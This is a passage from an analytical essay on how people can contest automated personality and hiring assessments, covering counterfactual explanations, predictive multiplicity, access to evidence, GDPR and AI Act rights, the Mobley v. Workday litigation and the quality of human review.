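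Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who spend the same way as Person d are highly neurotic. With a cut-off of 0.5, the data support labelling all 100 as highly neurotic, although the label is false for 30 of them. An employer that adopts this cut-off accepts those 30 errors in advance.

Freiesleben and colleagues then distinguish four levels of contestability, listed here from strongest to weakest.

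| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision about this person does not fit the facts | Relevant facts that the model did not use |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision about this person is not the one their data support | Wrong input values, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision for this person's data or for similar data | A correct intuition that conflicts with a counterfactual or an Anchors explanation |
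| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for this person's data or for similar data | A correct intuition that conflicts with a LIME explanation |

They argue that explanation methods reach only the two weakest levels. Most models make some mistakes, so a mistake about someone similar to Person d is not enough to overturn the decision about Person d.

### Why a near neighbour proves so little

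Their theorem about counterfactuals starts from the intuition that people with nearly identical data should get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a nearly identical person, usually a hypothetical one, who would get a different decision. If the intuition is correct for these two people, they should get the same decision, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them.

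The theorem does not identify which one. To show why this matters, Freiesleben and colleagues build a model with one input, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1. The true probability that a person has the trait is *x*, and the cut-off is 0.5. The model estimates the probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise.

| | *x* | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
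|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | No | No |
| Counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | No | Yes |

(The published example puts the counterfactual at 0.25, but the model's estimate is then exactly 0.50, which is not above the cut-off. Moving it to 0.26 fixes this.)

If the trait were conscientiousness, the applicant would learn that someone almost identical to her had passed, and she would reasonably feel wronged, even though the model was right about her and wrong about the other person. The employer could make its decisions consistent by rejecting both.

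Relying on near neighbours is also a problem because any cut-off on a continuous scale separates some people who are almost identical, even if the model is perfect. A very close counterfactual may show only that the applicant was near the cut-off.

In a similar example with LIME, the model's estimate falls as *x* rises at *x* = 0.6, whereas the true probability rises. A LIME explanation would show the estimate falling, and an applicant at that point who expected the probability to rise with *x* would be right. But for everyone within 0.1 of her, both the estimate and the true probability are above 0.5, so all the decisions are correct.

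The argument about Anchors is less convincing. Anchors finds conditions under which a model almost always gives similar people the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues compare its output with a person's belief that certain facts are sufficient for the opposite decision. In their counterexample the person is at 0.55, but the rule meant to conflict with the model covers only people below 0.5. If a correct rule did cover the person and the model had decided otherwise, the decision itself would be wrong.

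This flaw gives little reason to use explanation methods, because the applicant could prove the error from the rule and the decision alone, without an Anchors explanation. It is also hard to think of a rule for deciding from someone's purchases whether they are neurotic.

### A wrong entry in the data

Evidence of a wrong input is much more useful to Person d. Suppose the bank had filed Person d's monthly insurance premiums under subscriptions. If the model labels Person d neurotic from the recorded data but not from the corrected data, and the second result is correct, then the original label was wrong.

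To make this argument, person d needs a list of the data the model used and the ability to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

Only running the model again would show whether the correction changes Person d's result. The counterfactual explanation cannot show this, because it required changes to two features and the correction lowers only the subscription figure. The correction also raises the insurance figure, and frequent insurance payments helped to produce the neurotic label for another person in the study.

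Huang and Grote make a similar point with the fictional Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the mistake if the bank told her it would have approved her with a ratio below a certain figure, since her real ratio is already lower. But the bank might give her a counterfactual about something else. The bank could more easily show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

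This argument assumes that the model is otherwise right, which is a strong assumption given how weak the spending models' predictions were. Person d might really be highly neurotic, in which case the wrong entry produced the right label by accident and correcting the entry would make the label wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an employer that rejects the assumption has to doubt the model it relies on. This is a good answer to the employer, which cannot reasonably rely on the model to reject people but dismiss its output when someone corrects the data. But it shows only that the employer should change the decision to be consistent. It doesn't show that Person d is not neurotic. The same assumption would count against Person d if the corrected data produced the same label.

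### Equally good models that disagree

Even if person d's data are entirely correct, the result might still depend on chance. A random forest trains each of its trees on a random selection of the data, so training it again from a different starting number produces a slightly different forest. The new forest may be just as accurate overall but label some people differently, which is called predictive multiplicity. Researchers call the collection of equally good models a Rashomon set.

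Freiesleben and colleagues count models as equally good only if they perform similarly and come from the same development process. This prevents someone from searching for an unusual model that happens to favour them.

Suppose the vendor trains 100 such models, and 65 class Person d as highly neurotic while 35 do not. The following argument gives a minimum for how often these models are wrong:

1. Person d's data support either "highly neurotic" or "not highly neurotic", but nobody knows which.
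2. If "highly neurotic" is correct, 35 models are wrong.
3. If "not highly neurotic" is correct, 65 models are wrong.
4. At least 35 of the 100 are therefore wrong, so a model picked at random is wrong about Person d with a probability of at least 0.35.

In general:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min\{P(\hat d=1),\,P(\hat d=0)\}$$

The figure of 0.35 is an estimate for all the models the vendor might have trained, because it comes from a sample of 100, and its 95% margin runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.44. Very small samples also tend to understate the disagreement. If the possible models were evenly split, the true minimum would be 0.50, but two models picked at random would agree half the time, so the average estimate would be only 0.25.

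The theorem concerns a model picked at random, before anyone knows what that model will decide. Person d already has a label, so the theorem does not establish that this label has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. If "highly neurotic" is the label the data support, it is correct however many other models disagree.

The minimum can also never exceed 0.5, so it is not enough by itself to establish that a decision is probably wrong. A decision can be wrong even when all the models agree, because they may all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

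Freiesleben and colleagues include multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversing an assessment. This seems too strong for a split of 65 to 35, because neither the employer nor Person d has a good reason to prefer the employer's model to the 35 that disagree with it, or those 35 to the employer's. The split does meet Huang and Grote's triggering standard, since it shows a serious possibility of error.

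Disagreement on this scale may be uncommon. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will reoffend. They built 78 similarly accurate alternative models and tested them on people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people. The models gave quite different weights to the same features, yet they disagreed mostly about people close to the cut-off.

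Person d had one of the highest neuroticism scores in the spending study, so a real retraining might well produce less disagreement than the invented 35 in 100. Disagreement would probably be more common among people with scores near the middle. Singh and Castillo also required their models to meet extra conditions, for example that signs of rehabilitation could never raise a person's risk, which may have made the models agree more. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites research in which predictions varied most near the cut-off and minority groups were disproportionately affected.

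Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal", because people get the benefit of the doubt without having to object. The policy wrongly flagged 28% of those who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for the ordinary scoring models they started from. But it missed 31% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the ordinary models.

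The idea is harder to apply to hiring, because a retailer with 20 interview places still has to leave someone out even if it gives everyone their best score. In mental health it isn't clear which score is favourable, since a patient who gets the benefit of the doubt and is scored as not depressed may lose access to treatment.

A developer may need to train only a few hundred models. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) calculate the same minimum for each person and call it the conflict ratio. On a dataset of criminal defendants, 500 simple decision trees disagreed about 48% of the people, and a complete set of more than two million disagreed about 52%. The developer will miss much of the disagreement unless they vary the training data as well as the model's settings.

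A vendor could object that Frohnapfel and colleagues, in two of their experiments, accepted any model whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best. An employer could reasonably argue that a model with 68% accuracy is not as good as one with 78%. Whoever calculates the conflict ratio therefore has to justify the margin.

A vendor that rents a language model from another company usually cannot retrain it. It could instead vary the wording of its instructions, the order of the examples or the version of the model, and count how often the label changes. This would be a fair substitute for retraining only if the vendor might just as easily have chosen those alternatives.

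### Evidence the model never used

Both arguments leave the vendor's choice of features unchallenged. Person d could also present facts the model did not use. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if taking them into account would change the decision. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces earlier drafts and handwritten notes.

Huang and Grote describe a fictional man, Yaojun, whom a hospital's model classifies as at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual explanation shows him that the model relied on his diet, but he still needs to know about iron, fatigue and his own illness to see why the link between vegan diets and fatigue does not apply to him.

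Suppose person d spent four years answering calls from angry customers and received excellent reviews for staying calm. How much this work record proves depends on what the retailer was trying to find out.

- The model was trained to predict whether someone would score in roughly the top third on a neuroticism questionnaire. The work record says little about that, although Person d could take the questionnaire.
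- If the retailer wanted to know about the trait itself, the record is modest evidence. Some people worry constantly and still behave calmly at work.
- If the retailer wanted to know who would be good with customers, the record is better evidence than anything in Person d's card payments.

Person d should therefore ask the retailer what it was trying to predict before arguing about whether the prediction was right. Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision maker's own aims, and a retailer hiring cashiers presumably cares about how well they do the job. If the retailer says it cares about the trait for its own sake, the test is harder to justify.

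Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of new evidence with a theorem. If the employer had the best possible predictions both with and without the additional facts, using those facts would never increase the expected number of wrong decisions. As stated, the theorem holds only when the cut-off is 0.5.

Suppose a clinic flags anyone with more than a 20% chance of depression. It has 1,000 patients, each with a 15% chance, so it flags nobody and misses 150 cases. New information then shows that 500 of them have a 5% chance and 500 have a 25% chance. The clinic flags the second group and finds 125 cases, but it also flags 375 people who are not depressed and misses 25 cases in the first group. Total errors rise from 150 to 400.

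The clinic is still better off by its own standards, because its low cut-off implies that it considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm. If errors are weighted that way, their total falls from 600 to 475 and the principle holds.

The theorem also assumes that the employer sees the new facts whatever they show. Applicants will send good references and leave out bad ones, so an employer has to allow for what it has not received. This is a reason to check Person d's reviews with their former manager, but not to ignore them.

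### Who chooses the questions

Most decisions have many true counterfactual explanations. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a rejected job applicant who would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. An employer that wants to avoid trouble will tell him about the experience. Philosophers call this selective use of true explanations "explanation hacking". Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh suggest giving people the explanation that best helps them understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this is not enough, because Kenji has grounds to object if changing his race alone would have changed the result, even if race was not the main reason for his rejection.

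When someone objects that an assessment was discriminatory, the features that matter are usually ones people can't easily change, such as race, sex or age. Advice on how to get a better result next time should leave those features out, so one explanation can seldom both support an objection and provide that advice.

Testing the prohibited features one at a time may miss discrimination. A model might reject a black woman, a white woman and a black man with the same qualifications but accept a white man. Changing only the black woman's race or only her sex would not change the decision, but changing both would. To rule this out, someone has to test every combination of changes. With five yes-or-no features there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, and with 20 there are more than a million. If each of the five features had three alternatives instead of one, there would be 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023.

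A computer can run 31 tests almost instantly, so the number of tests for a short list matters mainly when the applicant has to choose which ones to request. A more serious problem is that many models do not contain the prohibited features. The features in the spending study came from people's transactions, so Person d could not ask what would have happened if they had been a man. The model did use purchases of clothing and beauty products, which may indicate a person's sex. To investigate that, someone would have to compare results across groups of people.

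Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model a limited number of times. Kyle Behm could have asked whether a better personality score would have got him an interview, and then whether a different race would have. The employer could no longer choose only the explanations that suited it. People also know things about themselves that no automatic procedure would test.

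Behm would still have needed evidence about his illness and his work. Huang and Grote say his previous job reports indicated that the illness had not affected his performance. Another applicant could receive the same counterfactual and be unable to use it because her illness had affected her performance.

The number of questions has to be limited because someone who asked enough could reconstruct the model or work out sensitive information from the answers. But people may not know which questions are worth asking. Person d could use ten questions to check the most likely errors first or to cover different kinds of spending, but neither plan would guarantee finding anything. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing case workers who know the law, the statistics and the particular model, and publishing a summary of the features that usually matter most.

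### Cost, gaming and secrecy

Case workers would probably cost more than the computing. A supermarket chain that rejects thousands of applicants a month could not give each of them an hour with a case worker. It could automatically show everyone the recorded data and the conflict ratio, and reserve the case workers for people who object.

Another objection is that people who understand a model can game it. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people are best placed to do so, which could increase inequality. This is a stronger argument against publishing the whole model than against letting someone challenge a past result. Person d cannot change last year's spending, and correcting a misfiled insurance payment is not gaming. They could still use what they learn to help with their next application.

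Trade secrecy mainly affects what-if access. A vendor reveals little by reporting that 35 of 100 models disagreed or by accepting a work record. Answering what-if questions reveals more about how the model works, so the vendor might prefer confidential testing by a court or a data protection authority.

Critics also ask why software should have to meet demands that nobody makes of human recruiters, such as letting applicants test alternative versions of themselves. Huang and Grote take this worry seriously and leave open how much burden is acceptable, but they point out that leaving everything to expert inspection gives the individual no part in the process. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and question whether an organisation that cannot support challenges should automate the decision at all. Their position is more persuasive for jobs and care than for advertising, where a wrong label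 does the person little harm.

### Whether the law already grants this evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that Europeans may already have a right to all this evidence under the GDPR. Their argument is strong for the recorded data, because the right of access covers them. Article 22's right to express a point of view seems to include submitting a work record.

What-if access is less certain. The CJEU thought a counterfactual might be enough for CK, which comes close to answering a what-if question, but the judges did not say that she could choose the question.

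The weakest claim is that a proper explanation includes predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues cite the recital under which controllers should minimise the risk of errors. But the explanation has to describe the procedure actually applied, and nobody applied the other 99 models to Person d. A regulator might use the duty to limit errors to demand a test for multiplicity without Person d gaining a right to see the result.

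Frohnapfel and colleagues instead look to the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how accurate the systems are for "specific persons". They suggest using the conflict ratio to do this. However, the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a vendor could argue that figures for men and women or for different age groups are enough. The documentation also goes to authorities and deployers, not to applicants. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that deployers use the ratio to find doubtful cases and involve a person in deciding them, but acknowledge that this goes beyond the Act's current requirements.

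For now, Person d's best chance is probably to ask for the recorded data, correct the insurance payments and send the work record with a request for human intervention. Article 22 does not specify how much weight the reviewer must give to four years of good reviews.

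## Who must answer, and how a challenge is reviewed

If Person d sends the retailer a corrected insurance record and four years of good reviews, someone has to read them and change the result if the evidence justifies it. That obligation comes from accountability, not from an explanation.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an appeals panel. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

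An explanation is only the first part of accountability. A retailer could send every rejected applicant a faithful explanation of their score and still not be accountable to them, because nobody can make it answer a question or reverse a rejection. Kyle Behm, by contrast, never received a proper explanation of his score, but the EEOC could investigate the companies, and two of them settled with him.

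### Five ways a challenge can fail

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five barriers to challenging an automated decision. The examples in the table apply them to a rejected job applicant.

| Failure | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | She receives a rejection without a reason | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | She learns that she scored low on conscientiousness but cannot check or test the score | Access to evidence |
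| Evidence without a forum | She can show that the taxi rides were her brother's, but the employer accepts no appeals | Compulsory appeal routes |
| Forum without standards | A recruiter reads her appeal but has no criteria for deciding it | Published standards and a record of past decisions |
| Standards without remedies | The recruiter agrees that the score was wrong, but the rejection stands | Compulsory correction |

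Stewart argues that research and regulation have concentrated on opacity. To find out whether access to evidence matters more, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system won or settled favourably in 101 of 109 cases. Those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11, and that success came from public and political pressure. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference among people who had evidence. In four cases, people received a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four failed.

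These figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Lawyers tend to turn down cases they can't prove, and Stewart says this selection almost certainly accounts for the pattern. One person coded all the cases, and another table in the paper lists 13 finished cases without evidence instead of 11.

Stewart's coding rule also builds some of the result into the measurement. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims were only general. Plaintiffs with specific claims usually have better cases, whether or not they have access.

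Even with full access to the evidence, plaintiffs lost six cases against online platforms. Stewart attributes these losses to a federal law that shields platforms from liability.

### Letting people test the system

Stewart's remedy for explanation without evidence is a right to "counterfactual interrogation". It resembles the limited questioning that Huang and Grote propose, but Stewart specifies the procedure:

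1. After an adverse decision, the person has 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system.
2. The organisation must provide the same version of the model that made the decision. If it has not kept that version, the reviewer presumes in the person's favour.
3. The person submits up to 50 altered versions of their data and sees the score, its margin of error and its percentile rank for each, but not the model itself.
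4. If a change that should be irrelevant moves the result far enough, the person has grounds for appeal, and the organisation has to justify the difference.

A challenge has sufficient grounds if changing an input turns a rejection into an acceptance or shifts the result by more than 15 percentile points. In Stewart's invented example, Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71, so the employer must explain why the year should matter.

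Stewart disputes the usual objection that applicants would use the tests to game the system, arguing that 50 queries are too few to map a model with dozens of inputs. Stewart also points out that American civil rights groups have long sent matched pairs of testers to landlords without making housing decisions unworkable. Cheating by organisations seems the greater danger, because a company could make its software behave well whenever it detected a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced audits with unusual test cases, and penalties for companies that treat test queries differently.

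Random variation is a more awkward problem. Privacy International found that one platform gave identical CVs scores on both sides of a pass mark. On such a system Maria might get an acceptance without changing anything. Suppose that random variation alone has a 5% chance of turning her rejection into an acceptance on each query. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 is:

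$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

Maria would therefore need to repeat both versions several times and compare the averages, which uses up her queries. Stewart estimates the ordinary variation at 2 to 5 percentile points, but this estimate comes from informal testing that nobody has validated.

The method also suits some psychological assessments much better than others. It could show that an interview tool lowers an applicant's extraversion score when only her name changes. It would help Behm little, because he objected to the questions themselves rather than to how the software processed his answers.

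Cost also makes the right easier for some people to use than others. Stewart expects few people to use it and estimates that 4% of American credit users dispute their files each year, but gives no source for the figure. Most people would probably need professional help to decide what to test, so Stewart proposes plain-language reports, publicly funded testing services and standard sets of tests that run automatically on request.

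### Fixed rules and open standards

Stewart says much less about the appeal itself. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban dealt with this in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), where they compare rights to contest in two ways. A right can consist of precise rules or of open standards that somebody has to interpret. It can also deal mainly with procedure, or add substantive law about who should win. This gives four models, each with an existing example:

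| | Mainly procedure | Procedure and substance |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise rules** | US copyright law's system of notices and counter-notices for removing online material | US law on credit card billing errors |
| **Open standards** | The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision | The European right to have search results about oneself delisted |

American billing law lists what counts as an error. A cardholder who reports one in time need not pay the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates, and the issuer has a deadline. The GDPR lets a rejected applicant contest the decision but does not set out the steps, the deadline for a new decision or the test for success. This right to contest therefore risks being, in Stewart's terms, a forum without standards.

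A billing-style rule would work well for a misfiled insurance payment, requiring the employer to correct the entry, run the model again and keep the application open in the meantime. A claim that someone is more conscientious than the software's score suggests needs a standard instead, and a reviewer with enough time to apply it, because no list of errors could specify in advance what would prove the claim. A law could reasonably use both, with fixed deadlines for every challenge and a reviewer's judgment only for disputes about the trait.

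### Mobley v. Workday

Before anyone can review a challenge, the assessed person has to find out which company must answer it. The leading American case is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, whose software handles job applications for thousands of employers. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

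Mobley alleges that many of the jobs also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). He claims that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on these tests and that the software then screens them out.

Workday replied that it only sells software and that discrimination law applies to employers. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in July 2024. The federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, even if software performs that function.

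Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know about the screening, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor is not liable either, apparently nobody is. She thought the word "agent" was there to close this gap.

Lin dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated on purpose and that it was an employment agency, since it does not find candidates for employers. The main claim that survived was disparate impact, which alleged that the tools disadvantaged protected groups, regardless of intent.

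She also explained that a vendor is not responsible when it takes no part in the decision, as when an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), she used the same distinction to decide who could join a nationwide age discrimination claim. People aged 40 or over qualify if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically. People screened only on criteria the employer chose do not qualify.

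A conscientiousness score from card payments would fall on the vendor's side of this line, even if the retailer set the cut-off, because the vendor's model produced the score. A questionnaire that the retailer wrote and weighted would be closer to the spreadsheet. Many products lie between the two, such as a model that a vendor fits to each client's successful staff. Workday can still argue that any disparity comes from employers' preferences, a question Lin left for a later stage.

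Personality tests may involve another company. Mobley's complaint mentions a connector that brings in assessments from pymetrics. Workday's lawyers said, without offering evidence, that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. If that is right, an applicant might have to work out whether the employer, the platform or the test's maker was responsible for her score.

### Who holds the evidence

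The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the records that would show what the software did. Workday stores the applicants' data, but its contracts with employers bar it from accessing confidential personal data except under a court order. In 2025 Lin thought this exception would probably allow Workday to identify the people to notify.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler took a narrower view when the plaintiffs asked for the data as evidence. She ruled on 29 May 2026 that the exception did not give Workday legal control of its customers' data, so Workday did not have to produce them. The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed third parties, some of whom replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the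 court found in July that Workday did not possess the data either, because they sit in separate, password-protected customer accounts.

Beeler also let Workday withhold its bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. Workday must hand over the reports it files with the government about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire. HR Dive reports that, under another order, the list of employers that had switched on the AI features goes to an outside administrator, who checks whether people are eligible to join the case.

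On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI scored them. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it.

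The plaintiffs have to prove their case, and 15,000 unsupported claims would be a poor basis for judgment. But most of the missing evidence is in accounts that Workday hosts and says it isn't allowed to open. This is Stewart's second failure on a large scale, and it has persisted through more than three years of litigation with lawyers on both sides.

Workday also points out that people reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, so their reports can't show whether the features matter. That would require comparing rejection rates among all applicants to the two groups of employers.

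The case has otherwise moved slowly in the plaintiffs' favour. Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists rulings in June and July 2026 that allowed the claims under Californian law to continue and denied Workday an early appeal over the age claim. However, the court struck out a new theory that Workday was the direct employer, because the theory went beyond the changes the judge had allowed (Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). On 9 March 2027 Lin will hear the plaintiffs' request for class actions and Workday's request to break up the age claim. She has not decided whether any tool discriminated.

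The dispute has also moved away from personality testing. Workday's November filing lists three challenged features, two that match applicants to jobs and one that finds past applicants for recruiters. A ruling on these features would establish who answers for a vendor's score, but it might not examine Mobley's complaint about tests and depression.

### The human reviewer

Employers often answer objections to automated scores by pointing to the recruiter who makes the final decision. Under the European data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, the recruiter's involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The recruiter must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

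Courts can test whether human review of an automated decision was meaningful. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic.

Staff who can override an automated assessment may rarely do so. From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, partly by rating their readiness to work, and the profile determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile the computer assigned, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal later ruled against the scheme, which ended in December 2019.

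Reviewers should rarely change scores that are usually right, so a low override rate doesn't by itself prove that they are careless. Comparing how they treat right and wrong scores is more informative. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova could make this comparison in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) because a technical fault had caused a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania to show its staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval.

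This is the best evidence that human review can work. However, the hotline staff had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, while a recruiter with a conscientiousness score and a CV has very little to check the score against. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people chose between job candidates with help from simulated AI that favoured one race. They chose candidates of each race at equal rates without the biased advice, but followed the AI's preference in up to 90% of cases when they received it.

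Appeals may catch mistakes that routine review of every score misses, because the reviewer knows that somebody disputes the result and has their evidence to read. Figures from American health insurance are encouraging. Private Medicare insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

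Together these percentages mean that appeals reversed about 10% of all refusals. Nobody knows how many of the other refusals were wrong. People probably appeal when their case is strong, so the 81.7% can't be applied to those who didn't appeal. Both people and software issued the refusals, and a doctor can often settle an appeal by supplying a missing document. An applicant who disputes a trait has no such document, and might expect a lower success rate.

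### What psychologists owe the people they test

Psychologists faced many of these questions before software developers did. The American Psychological Association's ethics code makes psychologists responsible for interpreting and using a test properly, even when an automated service scores it. They must also take reasonable steps to make sure someone explains the results to the person tested.

This duty to explain could serve as a model for automated assessment, but it does not apply where the nature of the relationship rules out an explanation, such as in pre-employment screening, provided that the psychologist has made this clear beforehand. Behm might therefore have received no explanation from a human psychologist either. The code also binds only psychologists, so a vendor that employs none does not have to follow it.

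The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the association publishes with two educational bodies, go further on challenges. One standard entitles people to a fair process for disputing test results and to information about any means of recourse, but it covers education and professional credentials, not hiring. A student who disputes an exam score therefore has a stronger claim under the profession's own rules than a job applicant who disputes a personality score.

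Psychologists also have to protect test security. If the questions and scoring keys circulate, people can rehearse the answers and the scores lose their meaning. The ethics code therefore separates test data, such as a person's own answers and scores, from test materials, such as the questions and manuals. Psychologists generally release the data to a person who asks for it, unless this risks substantial harm or misuse. They generally keep the materials secure.

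The US Supreme Court applied a similar idea in *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979). A union was contesting the company's rejection of employees who had failed aptitude tests, and it wanted the tests, the answer sheets and the scores. The company offered to give the tests and answer sheets to a psychologist the union chose. The Court held that the labour board should not have ordered the company to give these materials directly to the union. It also let the company require employees' consent before disclosing their individual scores.

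An independent expert of this kind would suit disputes over automated scores well. The expert could run the model, read the validity studies and advise the applicant without publishing anything, much as a European court can inspect a trade secret. The applicant would still depend on the expert's reading, but the expert would be working for her. The union could pay for its psychologist, but most rejected applicants have no union to pay for one.

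Security is also a weaker reason for secrecy when a model uses data from card payments or old social media posts, because there are no test questions to leak.

Tad Hirsch and colleagues tried to build ways of challenging an assessment into the software itself. In *Designing Contestability* (2017), they describe a tool that assesses psychotherapists from recordings of their sessions. It transcribes a session, labels what the therapist says (for example, as a question or a reflection of what the client has said) and calculates overall ratings for qualities such as empathy. *Automated quality assessment of cognitive behavioral therapy sessions*, which describes a similar tool, acknowledges that such assessment amounts to "automatic evaluation of one's job performance".

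Hirsch and colleagues thought therapists should be able to trace a rating back through the labels to the transcript and recording. A therapist who disagreed with a low rating could then find the remark the software had misread. They also recommended introducing such tools gradually, with expert users who could report mistakes, and giving people a way to ask questions and record their disagreement. Several recorded objections to the same kind of label could reveal a fault in the model that no single therapist would notice.

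The team later tested the tool with 21 therapists and trainees, who each held a ten-minute session with an actor playing a client. All of them were satisfied with the feedback, and 83% found it consistent with their own view of how they had done. In interviews, however, the therapists discussed surveillance, possible misuse of the ratings by employers, and how objective and reliable the tool was. Hirsch and colleagues titled the resulting paper *It's Hard to Argue with a Computer* (2018), even though the participants had professional training, a transcript in front of them and no job at stake.
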